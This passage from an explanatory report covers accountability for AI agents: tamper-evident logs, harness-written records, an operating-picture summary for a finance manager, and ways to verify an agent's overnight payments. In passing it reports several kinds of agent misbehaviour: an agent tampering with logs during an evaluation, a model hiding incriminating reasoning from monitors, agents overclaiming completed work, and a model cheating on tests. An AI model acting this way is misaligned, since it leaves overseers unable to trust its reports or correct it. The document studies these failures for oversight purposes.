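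Once the log includes the time, the rule is easy to check. If the employee approved draft 2 at 14:05 and the agent sent it at 14:06, the agent complied. If the approval came at 14:09, or if the employee had approved only draft 1, the agent violated the rule.

The proposition follows almost directly from the definitions, and Nian and colleagues admit that it is not deep. It is also a little stricter than real investigations, where fewer fields can sometimes prove a violation. If the only approval came after the email, for instance, investigators don't need to know which draft it was for. The proposition is most useful when a company is designing its log. Before the agent starts work, the company can list the fields needed to check each rule in the authority record and make sure that the harness saves them. Checking Marsh's limit of $60 per booking, for example, requires the booking number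 and the price of every change.

This approach works only for rules that a computer can check from recorded fields. Whether the email revealed a customer's identity depends on what its text means and what the recipient already knew. A person could judge that from a good log, but no single field would be enough to determine it.

### Tracing the people and programs behind an action

In the email example, responsibility may run from the employee to the agent, then to a skill (a packaged set of instructions an agent loads for a type of task), the email tool and the mail service. The person who approved the message is also involved. A log that named only the program that sent the email would be accurate but would not show who started the task or where the skill came from.

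Delegated credentials can identify the employee and the agent separately, but the investigator also has to connect entries from different systems. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on company servers, puts a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway logs every call, whether it was allowed or refused, and a trace ID that links related entries. It also saves a digital fingerprint of each tool's description when the company approves the tool, so that people can detect later changes. Without that fingerprint, an investigator might test today's version of a tool and wrongly conclude that the tool could not have caused last month's email.

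An investigator with a complete trace may find that a faulty skill caused the disclosure and still blame the manager who installed the skill untested.

A log entry for the second email might look like this:

```
run:           mail-2210
entry:         12
time:          2026-11-12 14:06:10 UTC
on behalf of:  J. Ortiz, account manager
agent:         mail-agent 3.2
skill:         client-updates 1.4
tool:          send_email
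input:         draft 2, to client@example.com
decision:      allowed
reason code:   PRIOR_APPROVAL_FOUND
approval:      entry 11
result:        accepted by mail server, message 77120
```

The reason code is a short standard label for why the harness allowed or refused a call. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposal for software that manages agents, recommends such codes. It also recommends that every tool's definition include its side effects and what to log about it. Programmers would then specify both once for each tool, before any agent uses it.

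The first log entry for a run should record the instruction, the permissions, and the versions of the authority record, model and harness. Otherwise, an investigator may judge the agent by instructions that somebody changed after the run.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

An employee who made a mistake, or a company facing a claim, may have a reason to alter the log. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such changes, and a common way to build one is a hash chain:

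h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the log's i-th entry and h(i) is the hash stored with it. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. With a good function, such as SHA-256, changing one letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Each hash is calculated from the one before, so it depends on all the earlier entries.

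SHA-256 produces numbers of up to 78 digits, so the example below uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting value, h(0), is 0.

| i | Entry e(i) | Calculation | Stored hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read customer record 482 | 0 × 31 + 482 = 482 | 482 |
| 2 | Employee approved draft 2 | 482 × 31 + 2 = 14,944 | 944 |
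| 3 | Sent draft 2 | 944 × 31 + 2 = 29,266 | 266 |

Suppose somebody wants to hide which customer's record the agent read, and changes 482 to 428 in the first entry. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 428 for the first hash, but the stored hash is 482. If they change that hash too, the second one no longer matches, because 428 × 31 + 2 is 13,270 and the hash should be 270. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every later hash, which changes the last one from 266 to 372.

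With a real hash function, the chain also reveals if someone has inserted an entry, removed one from the middle or changed the order.

### What a valid chain can still hide

Hash functions are public, so anyone who controls the whole log can recalculate the hashes. Cutting off the end is even easier. If someone deletes the third entry, the other two still have the correct hashes, 482 and 944. The investigator then sees a valid log in which an employee approved an email and the agent apparently never sent it. A crash can have the same effect.

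Keeping a copy of the latest hash somewhere the culprit cannot reach guards against both problems. If the harness had sent the number 266 to an outside party at 14:07, neither the rewritten log, which ends in 372, nor the shortened one, which ends in 944, would match it. Entries written since the last copy remain at risk, so if the harness sends a copy every hour, nearly an hour of entries could disappear unnoticed.

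In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) proposes a logging system for agents on personal computers and concedes that it does not protect against someone with full control of the computer, who could stop the logging program, change the stored entries and rebuild the history. This is a serious weakness if the computer's owner is the one who has to answer for the agent.

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log on four levels:

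| Level | Protection | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | None | Anyone with access can change an entry without detection |
| 1: append-only | Users cannot delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them | Someone who gets around the storage rules can change an entry and leave no trace |
| 2: hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the links after it | Someone can recalculate the chain or cut off its end, if nobody else has the latest hash |
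| 3: signed | Outsiders can check digital signatures on the entries without relying on the original system | Whoever has the signing key can sign a false version, and someone may still cut off the end |

Creating a digital signature requires a secret key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The levels rank techniques, not how far an outsider should trust a particular log. If a company keeps the signing key on the same machine as the log, an intruder on that machine may be able to sign false entries. A customer might reasonably prefer a hash-chained log if she has her own copy of its latest hash. Signing also has to happen early, since a signature added on Friday cannot prove that nobody changed the entry on Thursday.

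A log entry can be false even if nobody has altered it. The entry "Employee approved draft 2" may have the right hash and a valid signature even though a colleague clicked the button on the employee's unlocked computer. The mail tool may have reported success for a message that never arrived, or the clock may have been wrong. Hashes and signatures only make it possible to detect changes made after the harness wrote the entry, so an investigator has to check the entry against other evidence, such as the mail server's log.

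### Why the harness should write the log

If an agent writes its own log, everyone has to rely on its account of its work. A model may leave out a failed attempt or report a test that it never ran, even if nobody told it to hide anything. A hidden instruction in a web page could also mislead it into writing a false entry. Some agents may deliberately tamper with logs, as OpenAI's tried to do during the July evaluation. If the harness writes an entry whenever it runs a tool, the log does not depend on the model's honesty.

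Zhang applies this principle by treating the agent as untrusted and letting only the kernel, a small protected program, add entries to the log. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes another system that separates the agent from its log. The system adds an entry to a hash chain for every decision about a tool call, and adding each entry takes only 0.73 microseconds on average.

The agent must also be unable to change the finished log. A coding agent that can edit any file on a computer can edit a log stored there, so the harness should send log entries to a separate system that the agent has no permission to change.

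Even a well-protected harness can miss actions. If an agent writes a small program and runs it, the harness may log only "ran script" when the script has sent 300 emails. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) acknowledge a similar gap in their tool, which checks and logs calls before they run but misses any that bypass the software it monitors. A company can close part of the gap by sending all the agent's network traffic through a gateway.

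The harness isn't neutral either, because the deploying organisation or developer that controls it may be under investigation. This is another reason to give an outsider the latest hash.

### What a model's written reasoning can prove

The chain of thought that many models write before acting can be valuable evidence. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), checking it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only actions and outputs. In the email example, a line about rewording the message to get past the policy check would be a good reason to investigate, though the model might have considered the idea and rejected it.

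The lack of such a line is much weaker evidence. OpenAI had earlier concluded that models' control over their written reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to this kind of monitoring at the time. But in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than the previous one, had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language, though OpenAI researchers said the original news report had caused undue alarm.

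OpenAI's findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. The findings therefore don't show that Astra hides its intentions during ordinary office work, but they do mean that an investigator should not treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that nothing was wrong. OpenAI stressed the need for ways to audit models without relying on reading their reasoning.

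A company should still keep the model's reasoning if the developer makes it available, but label it as model output and store it separately from the events the harness recorded. A statement by the model that the employee approved the email does not satisfy the approval rule. The investigator needs the entry the harness logged when the employee approved it.

### How practical such a log is

Nian and colleagues support their proposal with a scan of existing agent software, a test of a runtime gate and an experiment with missing logs. All three use tools built by members of their group, and they say independent replication would strengthen the case.

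Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects with Agent Audit, a program that looks for security problems in source code without running it. It reported 617 problems and rated 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues infer that software with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs.

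This is indirect evidence, because a program's security doesn't determine how detailed its log is. The count may also include many false alarms. When the group scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the scanner, it automatically classified 615 of its 680 raw findings as likely false positives. In the six-project scan, only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. That scan gives reason to doubt open-source agents' logs, but it doesn't measure how many fail the five conditions, and it covered no commercial systems.

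Yuan and colleagues built a runtime gate that intercepts each tool call, searches the input for known signs of danger and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and adds a signed entry to a hash chain. The median delay over 1,000 calls on a local installation was 8.3 milliseconds, which would add about eight seconds to a run of that length. Few users would notice, since models often take one to thirty seconds to produce a single response.

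The gate wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries that resembled a known attack. At the same rate, an agent making 1,000 harmless calls overnight would cause about 12 false alarms. The gate also waits only five minutes for a reviewer, which is probably too short if the reviewer is asleep. The gate blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but Yuan and colleagues built the set from known techniques and warn that the gate may miss new ones.

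These results show that checking and signing every call can be fast, but not that the resulting log would resolve a real dispute. The gate records the program that made a call and the session it belonged to, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. Nian and colleagues have not yet taken a working system with a known violation and used its log to reach a verdict on all five conditions. They also give no guidance on how much coverage or fidelity is enough.

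### When the log is missing

Sometimes only the agents' text survives, for example when someone pastes it into a report and the log stays with another company. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover which agent wrote each passage when several produced the text together. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the model's choice of words. An auditor with all the keys can later find which agent's pattern best fits each passage.

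In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test, an AI model had to use records of failed runs to name the agent responsible for each failure. It was right in 0% to 4% of cases when the agents' names were removed, 21% to 24% after the method had restored the names as well as it could, and 33% to 54% with the original names.

That is a clear improvement, but a company that blamed an agent on this basis would be wrong about three times in four. The method also requires someone to set up the keys before the agents start work, and it assumes the agents are honest. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would show only who wrote a passage. In the email example, it might identify the agent that drafted the sentence with the disclosed information, but not whether anyone approved that sentence.

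### Privacy, staff surveillance and access

A detailed log can be a privacy risk. To investigate the email, the company needs the customer record the agent read and the message it sent, so the log holds another copy of the leaked information. Tool inputs may also contain passwords, which the harness should remove before it writes the entry.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that thorough logs can conflict with Europe's limits on holding personal data. They suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but do not show which of these would preserve enough evidence for an audit.

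The company can store personal content separately and put only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the text of the email after a few months without breaking the chain. If the recipient later produces her own copy, the company can check it against the hash. An investigator could still decide whether somebody had approved the email in advance, but couldn't judge whether it disclosed too much unless somebody had kept a copy of the text. The harness should add a secret random value before hashing short items such as dates of birth. Otherwise, anyone with the hash could recover the date by trying every possibility.

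An agent's log also records the people who supervise it. It might show that Owen Price approved three requests at two in the morning, spending four seconds on each. The company has good reason to want this information, because he may not have been reading the requests, or may have had too many to read. But if managers use approval times to rate their staff, people will soon learn to wait longer before clicking "yes". They may also discuss their doubts about an agent only where the harness does not record them, and the log will become less useful. Colleagues who never chose to use the agent can also appear in its log, for instance if it works in a shared inbox.

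The company should therefore decide what it will use the log for and tell its staff before the agent starts work. It could use totals to see whether reviewers are overloaded, and examine one person's approvals only when investigating a particular incident.

Access should depend on what each person needs to do. Marsh needs the full entries for her own tasks but not for another department's. The engineers who maintain the harness need errors and timings but seldom the text of messages. An investigator may need everything about one run, and the system should log that she opened it. Employees whose conduct is in question should be able to read the entries about themselves. If only managers can read the log, they can quote the parts that make a supervisor look careless and leave out the permissions they set for her.

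A passenger has a right to an explanation, but not to the travel plans of everyone else on Marsh's list. A plain hash chain makes this awkward, because checking her entry against the latest hash requires all the later entries too. Zhang instead uses a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. To check one entry in a log of 10,000, the passenger needs 14 other hashes, or 448 bytes. If she gets the root from someone other than the company, she can confirm that her entry is in the log without seeing anyone else's, but she cannot tell whether the company has given her every entry about her booking.

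## Why a complete log does not show whether the work is acceptable

On the evening of Tuesday, 24 November, the travel company's finance manager, Ruth Calder, leaves an agent to pay the supplier invoices due that week. By morning, the activity log holds 1,200 events, including 400 tool calls. The agent has changed 46 records and sent the bank six payments totaling $64,900. Its closing message reads, "All matched invoices due by Friday are paid. No errors."

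One of the six payments, for $18,400, is going to a bank account that the agent found in an email. The email said that Harbor Line, a coach company, had changed banks, and nobody phoned Harbor Line to check. The claim may well be true, but criminals send messages like this to steal payments, so careful finance departments confirm new bank details before they pay.

The harness logged every step correctly, and the hashes prove that nobody has altered an entry. Calder still can't easily tell from the log whether to let the payment go through. To decide, she needs the operating picture, which brings together what the agent did, what nobody has checked and how long she has to act.

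### Where the idea comes from

Military headquarters traditionally keep maps marked with the positions of friendly and enemy troops, so that a commander can see the situation without reading every message from the field. The US armed forces call the modern version a common operational picture, a single display of the relevant information that is identical for every command that uses it.

Emergency services have a similar need, because at a large flood the police, fire and ambulance crews may each know only part of what is happening. JESIP's *Common operating picture*, guidance for the British emergency services, describes an overview that people create by assessing and combining information from several sources. The overview should answer "What?", "So what?" and "What might happen in the future?" A list of every radio call would cover only part of the first question.

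*NIMS Basic* (2006), from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, calls for responders to keep updating their data throughout an incident. Calder doesn't need a live display while she is asleep, but she needs an up-to-date status report when she returns. A report the software produced at 03:00 could be wrong by 08:00 if the bank rejected a payment in between, so it should include the time at which it was last correct.

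### Three levels of awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley published the best-known model of situation awareness in 1995. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what is likely to happen next. JESIP's questions follow almost the same order.

For Calder, the levels look like this:

1. Harbor Line's account number changed last night, and $18,400 is going to the new account.
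2. Nobody has confirmed the change, so the money may be going to a thief.
3. The bank will release the payment at 10:30, and after that she may not get it back.

The log mainly helps Calder reach the first level. To reach the second, she has to know that a change of bank details needs confirmation, and to reach the third, she has to know the bank's timetable. The most important fact of the night is that nobody made a phone call, but the log has no entry for this because it records only what happened.

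Some entries do help with the higher levels. An approval shows that somebody accepted a change, and a note by the model may suggest why it trusted the email. But the reader has to know what to look for before she can find these entries.

An accurate log entry can also mislead a reader who doesn't know what the operator intended. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the autopilot did what they told it to do. A log would have shown a valid setting and a normal response, and only someone who knew the intended approach would have seen the danger.

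Researchers still argue about what situation awareness is. Some of Endsley's critics say that it belongs to a whole team and its equipment, not to one person's mind. This matters here because the person most likely to find the email odd may be the clerk who talks to Harbor Line every month, and he would never see a picture that only Calder reads.

### Why it is hard to catch up

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to think that Calder lacks more than information and could not catch up just by reading the log. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied people running industrial plants, argued that automation could make the hardest parts of their work harder.

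According to Bainbridge, an operator who runs a plant by hand remembers the predictions and decisions she has made from the readings, such as that a tank will be full by noon, rather than the raw readings themselves. This knowledge takes time to build, so operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system must act on very little information until she has had time to check and think.

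A clerk who paid the invoices herself would have gained the same kind of knowledge. She might have hesitated over the email, made a mental note to phone Harbor Line, and remembered it when the coach invoice came up two hours later. Calder comes in at eight without those memories.

Writing the log by hand would not necessarily have helped either. Plant managers used to make operators record readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reading a machine-written log probably requires even less attention.

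Endsley and Esin Kiris tested a related idea in 1995. People made navigation decisions for a car journey with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to make their next decision. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as people who decided for themselves, but understood them less well. The task was much simpler than paying a company's suppliers, and the participants were present while the computer worked. Even so, the result suggests that showing people the right data does not guarantee that they will understand it.

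According to the SA Technologies slides, people lose awareness when automation does the work because they monitor a reliable system less carefully, receive different feedback from it, and take in information passively. The first reason hardly applies to an absent supervisor during the run, since she isn't monitoring it, but it does apply when she reads the log in the morning. After fifty nights without a mistake, few people would read the next log closely.

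Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. An agent that works around obstacles can hide problems in the same way. For instance, if a supplier record is locked, the agent may find another way to change it, and the last log entry will still be marked successful.

Calder has until 10:30, while Bainbridge's operators might have only minutes or seconds to take over a plant. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure, so the extra time helps Calder, but only if she hears about the payment at eight.

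### The same night in the log and in the picture

The harness wrote one log entry before each tool call and one after it, which accounts for 800 of the 1,200 events. The others include the instruction, the agent's notes and the start and end of each phase. Six calls concern the payment to Harbor Line. In simplified form, the entries with their results look like this:

```
entry  time   call                   input                              decision  result
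0212   00:47  read_email             message 5518, "New bank details"   allowed   success
0214   00:47  update_supplier_bank   Harbor Line, account ending 4471   allowed   success
0216   00:48  update_supplier_phone  Harbor Line, number ending 0193    allowed   success
0871   02:39  match_invoice          HL-2083, $18,400, order 7719       allowed   success
0873   02:40  get_supplier_bank      Harbor Line, account ending 4471   allowed   success
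0875   02:41  create_payment         $18,400 to account ending 4471     allowed   success
```

"Success" means only that the software did what the agent asked. The harness allowed each call because Calder had given the agent permission to keep supplier records up to date and to pay approved invoices of up to $20,000 to the account on record. Each permission was reasonable on its own, but together they let an email redirect a payment.

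More than 650 entries about other work come between the change of phone number and the invoice. If Calder started reading at 08:00 and spent ten seconds on each of the 1,200 entries, she would finish at 11:20, fifty minutes after the bank released the money.

The operating picture for the same night fits on a page:

| Entry | Invoices, correct at 08:00 on 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decision needed by 10:30 | Release or cancel the $18,400 payment to Harbor Line. |
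| Task as the agent understood it | Pay approved invoices due by Friday, 27 November, to the account in each supplier's record. Keep those records up to date. |
| Present state | The bank has accepted six payments totalling $64,900 but has not released them. Another 27 invoices are scheduled for later dates. |
| Changes made | 46 records: 38 invoices, 6 payments, and Harbor Line's bank and contact records. |
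| Assumptions not checked | Harbor Line's new account is genuine. The only evidence is an email that arrived at 16:52 on 24 November. The invoice, dated 18 November, still shows the old account, ending 2206. The new phone number came from the same email. |
| Work unfinished | Five invoices have no matching order. Two of them are due on Friday. |
| People affected | Harbor Line, which is owed $18,400 and runs the company's airport coaches on Saturday, and the suppliers of the five unmatched invoices. |
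| What can be reversed, and until when | Calder can cancel any of the six payments until 10:30. After that, the company can only ask the receiving bank to return the money. She can restore the old supplier details at any time. |

The closing message left out what Calder most needed, though it was not exactly false. "All matched invoices" excluded the two unmatched ones due on Friday. "Paid" could make her think the money had already gone, when she still had two and a half hours to stop it. "No errors" was true of the software but not necessarily of the payment.

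The line about the task matters because an agent can follow its instructions exactly and still do something the person didn't intend. If Calder had meant the agent to correct only spelling mistakes and old addresses in the supplier records, and hadn't thought of bank accounts, she would see the misunderstanding in the second row, even if the email was genuine.

Unchecked assumptions need their own line, separate from unfinished work. The agent could easily list the five unmatched invoices because they are still to do. It treated the bank change as complete, so a list of open jobs would not include it. Several hours of later work may also depend on such an assumption. If the bank account is false, the supplier record, the payment and any confirmation to Harbor Line are wrong too.

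A time limit can matter more than the size of the mistake. Calder could correct a wrong address next week, but she has to deal with the payment before 10:30. Ranking the entries by amount would put the wrong one first if the largest payment were also the easiest to recover.

### Would a better rule be enough?

The company could prevent this mistake without an operating picture. The harness could hold any payment to an account whose details had changed in the past 30 days until somebody confirmed them, and record the confirmation in the log. It probably should, since a computer can enforce that rule more reliably than a tired manager can remember it.

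But somebody has to think of each rule in advance. The next mistake might be a duplicate invoice with a different number, or a payment to a hotel that had already cancelled the rooms. Calder cannot list every case, and the agent is useful partly because it can handle cases she did not foresee. An operating picture that lists the evidence for each important assumption may help her notice a problem that no rule covers.

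Much of the picture comes from the log, but the bank's deadline, the rows on Saturday's coaches and the need to confirm the account draw on knowledge from outside the run, so a program that only shortened the log would leave them out. The company could add some of them to the log, such as the bank's timetable, but someone or something would still have to connect them with the payment.

### Who writes it, and for whom

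If the agent writes the whole account of its work, it may leave out an assumption it never recognised as one. The harness can produce part of that account more reliably, without depending on what the agent reports. It can list the 46 changes by comparing the records before and after the run, and it can get the status of the payments and the time limit from the bank's system.

The unchecked assumptions are harder to deal with, because deciding which ones matter takes judgement. The harness could require the agent to name its evidence for every state-changing action. An entry such as "new account: email only" would at least show Calder how weak the evidence was. The agent could still name the wrong source, so each entry should cite the log entries it relies on, which for Harbor Line are 0212 and 0214.

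Other people need different parts of the record. Shi and DiFranzo suggest separate views for developers, operators, auditors, users and affected people, all linked to the same action identifier so that later explanations stay connected to the event. If the money disappeared, Harbor Line would need to know which invoice the company had tried to pay, who was responsible and whom to contact. It would not need to see the other five payments, nor would it have a right to.

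The `create_payment` entry by itself only records an event. It becomes what Shi and DiFranzo call accountability evidence when Calder can connect it to the permission she granted, the company's rule on bank changes, and someone with the power to cancel the payment.

The important facts may also be spread over several organisations. An opinion article in the Observer describes a hypothetical case in which one agent diagnoses a patient, another writes the prescription and a third dispenses the drug. Each company may have a log of its own agent's work, but no log records what one agent passed to the next. When the patient receives the wrong medicine, each company's log seems to show that the company was not at fault.

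The invoice run has a smaller version of the same problem. The mail provider's log shows that it delivered a message, the accounting system's log shows a permitted update, and the bank's log shows a valid order. To see why the payment is doubtful, somebody has to follow account 4471 through all three logs. The Observer article argues that a shared standard for recording handoffs will come slowly, because each company would be helping to create evidence against itself. The article offers no data for this, but the incentive is clear.

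Bainbridge cites a warning that a display well suited to normal conditions can conceal the start of abnormal ones. The same eight rows every morning might work well for ordinary invoices but have no obvious place for something nobody expected. She also speculated that people might learn less from information they could take in without thinking about it. If the row for unchecked assumptions shows "none" on most mornings, Calder may stop reading it.

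Her expertise could also fade. Bainbridge points out that people learn a process by using it and seeing the results, and that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual work. Calder probably knows why a new account and a new phone number in the same email are suspicious, but a successor who has never paid an invoice may not. The picture should therefore include both the assumptions and why they matter.

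### The auditor's test

Auditors have long had to make their work clear to people who did not see it. *AS 1215*, a standard from the PCAOB, the regulator of US public company auditors, covers the files they must keep. From the file, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand what procedures the team performed and when, what evidence it obtained, and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates they finished.

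A PCAOB background document traces the experienced-auditor test to a standard for government audits, and the rule in the Federal Register (2004) already included it. The latest amendments to AS 1215 take effect on 15 December 2026.

Calder could apply a similar test by giving the night's records to an accountant from another company. The accountant could tell from the log alone which calls the agent made and when. She would have trouble judging the agent's conclusion, because the log shows that the agent used the new account but not what justified it. She would also find no record of a reviewer. With the picture, she could see within a minute that the only evidence was an email and that Calder needed to make a decision.

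Three other parts of the standard would be useful for agents:

- Auditors must keep information about significant issues that contradicts their final conclusion. For the Harbor Line payment, that would include the old account number on the invoice, which a summary by the agent might naturally leave out.
- If the file doesn't show that the team did enough work, the auditor needs persuasive other evidence. A spoken explanation is not enough by itself, though it can clarify something in writing. Calder should treat the agent's answer to "why did you trust the email?" in the same way, particularly since a model can produce a plausible explanation that misrepresents what happened.
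- Auditors must identify all significant findings in a completion document, which may refer to other papers for the details. The operating picture can have the same relation to the log, with the few important matters on one page and references to the entries behind them.

The standard also calls for more documentation where the work needs more judgement. That suggests writing little about an invoice that matches its order exactly and much more about the decision to accept a new account.

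An audit file is still an imperfect model. The test is designed around an expert reader who has studied the company's industry, which leaves out a passenger and possibly Harbor Line. Auditors also have up to 14 days after issuing their report to assemble the final file, whereas Calder needs her picture by eight. And a file can pass the test even if the work was poor, because passing means only that an experienced outsider can understand the file well enough to judge the work.

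### What outsiders can see of existing agents

An organisation choosing an agent would want to know whether it provides more than a log. Shi and DiFranzo's review of 63 public documents about agents suggests that this is hard to find out. They looked for explicit evidence of each function and graded it as present, partial, unclear or absent. The table gives their results for the six central functions. Three rows add up to 62 because the reviewers judged the function not applicable in one document.

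| Function | Clearly present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| A log or other trace of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| When the agent must stop for approval | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent checks of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Ways to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Ways for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

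Few documents omitted the last four functions completely, but many mentioned human review, validation or rollback without specifying when the review took place, what evidence the checker used or which effects people could undo. A buyer reading "human in the loop" would not know whether the human saw the payment to Harbor Line before or after 10:30.

Under the grading rules, calling the same model again did not automatically count as an independent check, because it might repeat the first mistake. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery either. That makes sense for Harbor Line, since a second attempt at the payment could send another $18,400 to the wrong account. The only document with a clear way to challenge an action was about designing contestable AI in general and did not describe a working agent.

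Shi and DiFranzo found the same pattern when they separated the 46 research papers from the other 17 documents. Traces were clearly present in 28 of the papers and 9 of the other documents, while recovery was clearly present in 2 of the papers and none of the other documents. They also searched the texts for related words, and the average hit rate was 0.49 for words about tools and traces and 0.11 for words about checkpoints, independent checks, rollback and appeals. The word search is weak confirmation because they took the search terms from their own grading scheme.

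The documents were chosen by set criteria rather than at random, and those criteria may explain part of the gap between 40 and 1. To qualify, a document had to describe at least one mechanism between the model and the outside world, which favours documents about tools. The criteria also excluded general governance papers, which are more likely to include an appeals process.

Shi and DiFranzo used one primary grader and do not report testing how often a second reader would agree. Many of the grades were "partial", a grade on which two careful readers could easily differ. Some disagreement between graders would probably not erase a difference as large as 37 to 2, but it might erase the difference between 4 and 2.

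The review covered only public documents, so it may have missed an excellent way to cancel payments that a supplier describes only in a contract or an internal manual. Someone in Calder's position should therefore ask the supplier for a sample of what she would see at eight in the morning, including a payment she could still cancel.

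## Judging the result on return

At 08:00 on 25 November, Ruth Calder has two and a half hours before the bank releases six payments. She can't read 1,200 log entries in that time, but she can work through six steps:

1. Find out what has changed by looking in the bank, the accounting system and anywhere else the agent acted.
2. Compare the agent's actions with the authority she gave it.
3. Examine every action that is hard to reverse.
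4. Take a random sample of the rest.
5. Get an independent check of anything important that is still in doubt.
6. Accept, correct, reverse or escalate, and write down why.

Steps one to three come first because they are the most likely to reveal something urgent. A deadline can change the order. Calder should phone Harbor Line as soon as she learns that its bank details have changed, and continue the other steps while she waits for an answer.

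### Start with the bank, not the closing message

Calder logs in to the bank and finds six payments awaiting release, totaling $64,900. She then opens Harbor Line's record in the accounting system and sees the account ending in 4471. The two checks take five minutes, and she no longer has to rely on the agent's message for either fact.

Agents' reports of their own work are often unreliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the agent's own records contradicted it or did not support it, so some of these claims may have been true. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so the rate may be higher or lower for agents used inside companies.

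In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, though the agents had often done real work. One agent merged some code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the developer's proposed change still lacked the merged code. Another reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered the previous version. In both cases, checking the destination would have revealed the mistake sooner than rechecking the tests.

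A success message from another system may not be enough either. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which an agent tried to return an item to an online shop. The testers had forged the shop's success response, and the agent declared the job finished without checking the order's status. Even without forgery, a real system can accept a request and later fail to carry it out.

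Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false claims of completion more directly. They asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, some with planted defects. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it, yet agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 28% it did not mention the unread files.

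Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed more, 77%, but their readers would have known to look further. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding, with large sets of files and scattered evidence, so these rates probably overstate the problem for simple jobs.

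They suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, because a grader who sees a convincing summary may not check the work behind it, but they did not test this. Calder can check the bank first without knowing why an agent's report is wrong or whether the agent meant to mislead her.

### Compare the actions with the authority

The harness can automatically compare most actions with the permissions Calder gave the agent. All 46 changes pass, including the payment to Harbor Line.

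She therefore also has to ask whether she would have agreed if the agent had asked her. She would never have approved a change to a supplier's bank account based on an email alone, so her instruction was too broad. She should narrow it before the next run, even if the new account turns out to be genuine.

An agent can also get a result that looks good by a method nobody allowed. If it had edited the orders to fit the five unmatched invoices, the list of unmatched invoices would be empty, and a manager who looked only at that list would be pleased.

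METR (2026) had to decide how to treat such results when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the length of task the model could complete half the time in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
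| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. They differ only in how the same attempts were counted. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, and Calder should also count as failures any results the agent had no authority to obtain. She should decide this before she sees the results, because it is tempting to keep finished work.

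### Check every payment, then sample the rest

Suppose one of the night's 400 tool calls is harmful and Calder examines 40 of them at random. Her chance of examining the harmful call is 40 ÷ 400, or 10%. The other 90% of the time, she would see nothing wrong and the money would go out.

If she examines all six payments instead, she is certain to examine the one to Harbor Line. But the supplier's name, the order and the amount of $18,400 are all correct, so she will find the problem only if she compares the account on the payment, ending 4471, with the account on the invoice, ending 2206. Checking all six payments takes half an hour at five minutes each.

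Calder should include any earlier change that a payment depends on. A supplier record is easy to restore, so a list of irreversible actions would leave it out, but a false account number in it could redirect every later payment. She also has to check the bank details for the 27 invoices scheduled for later dates before the money goes, but she can do that in the afternoon.

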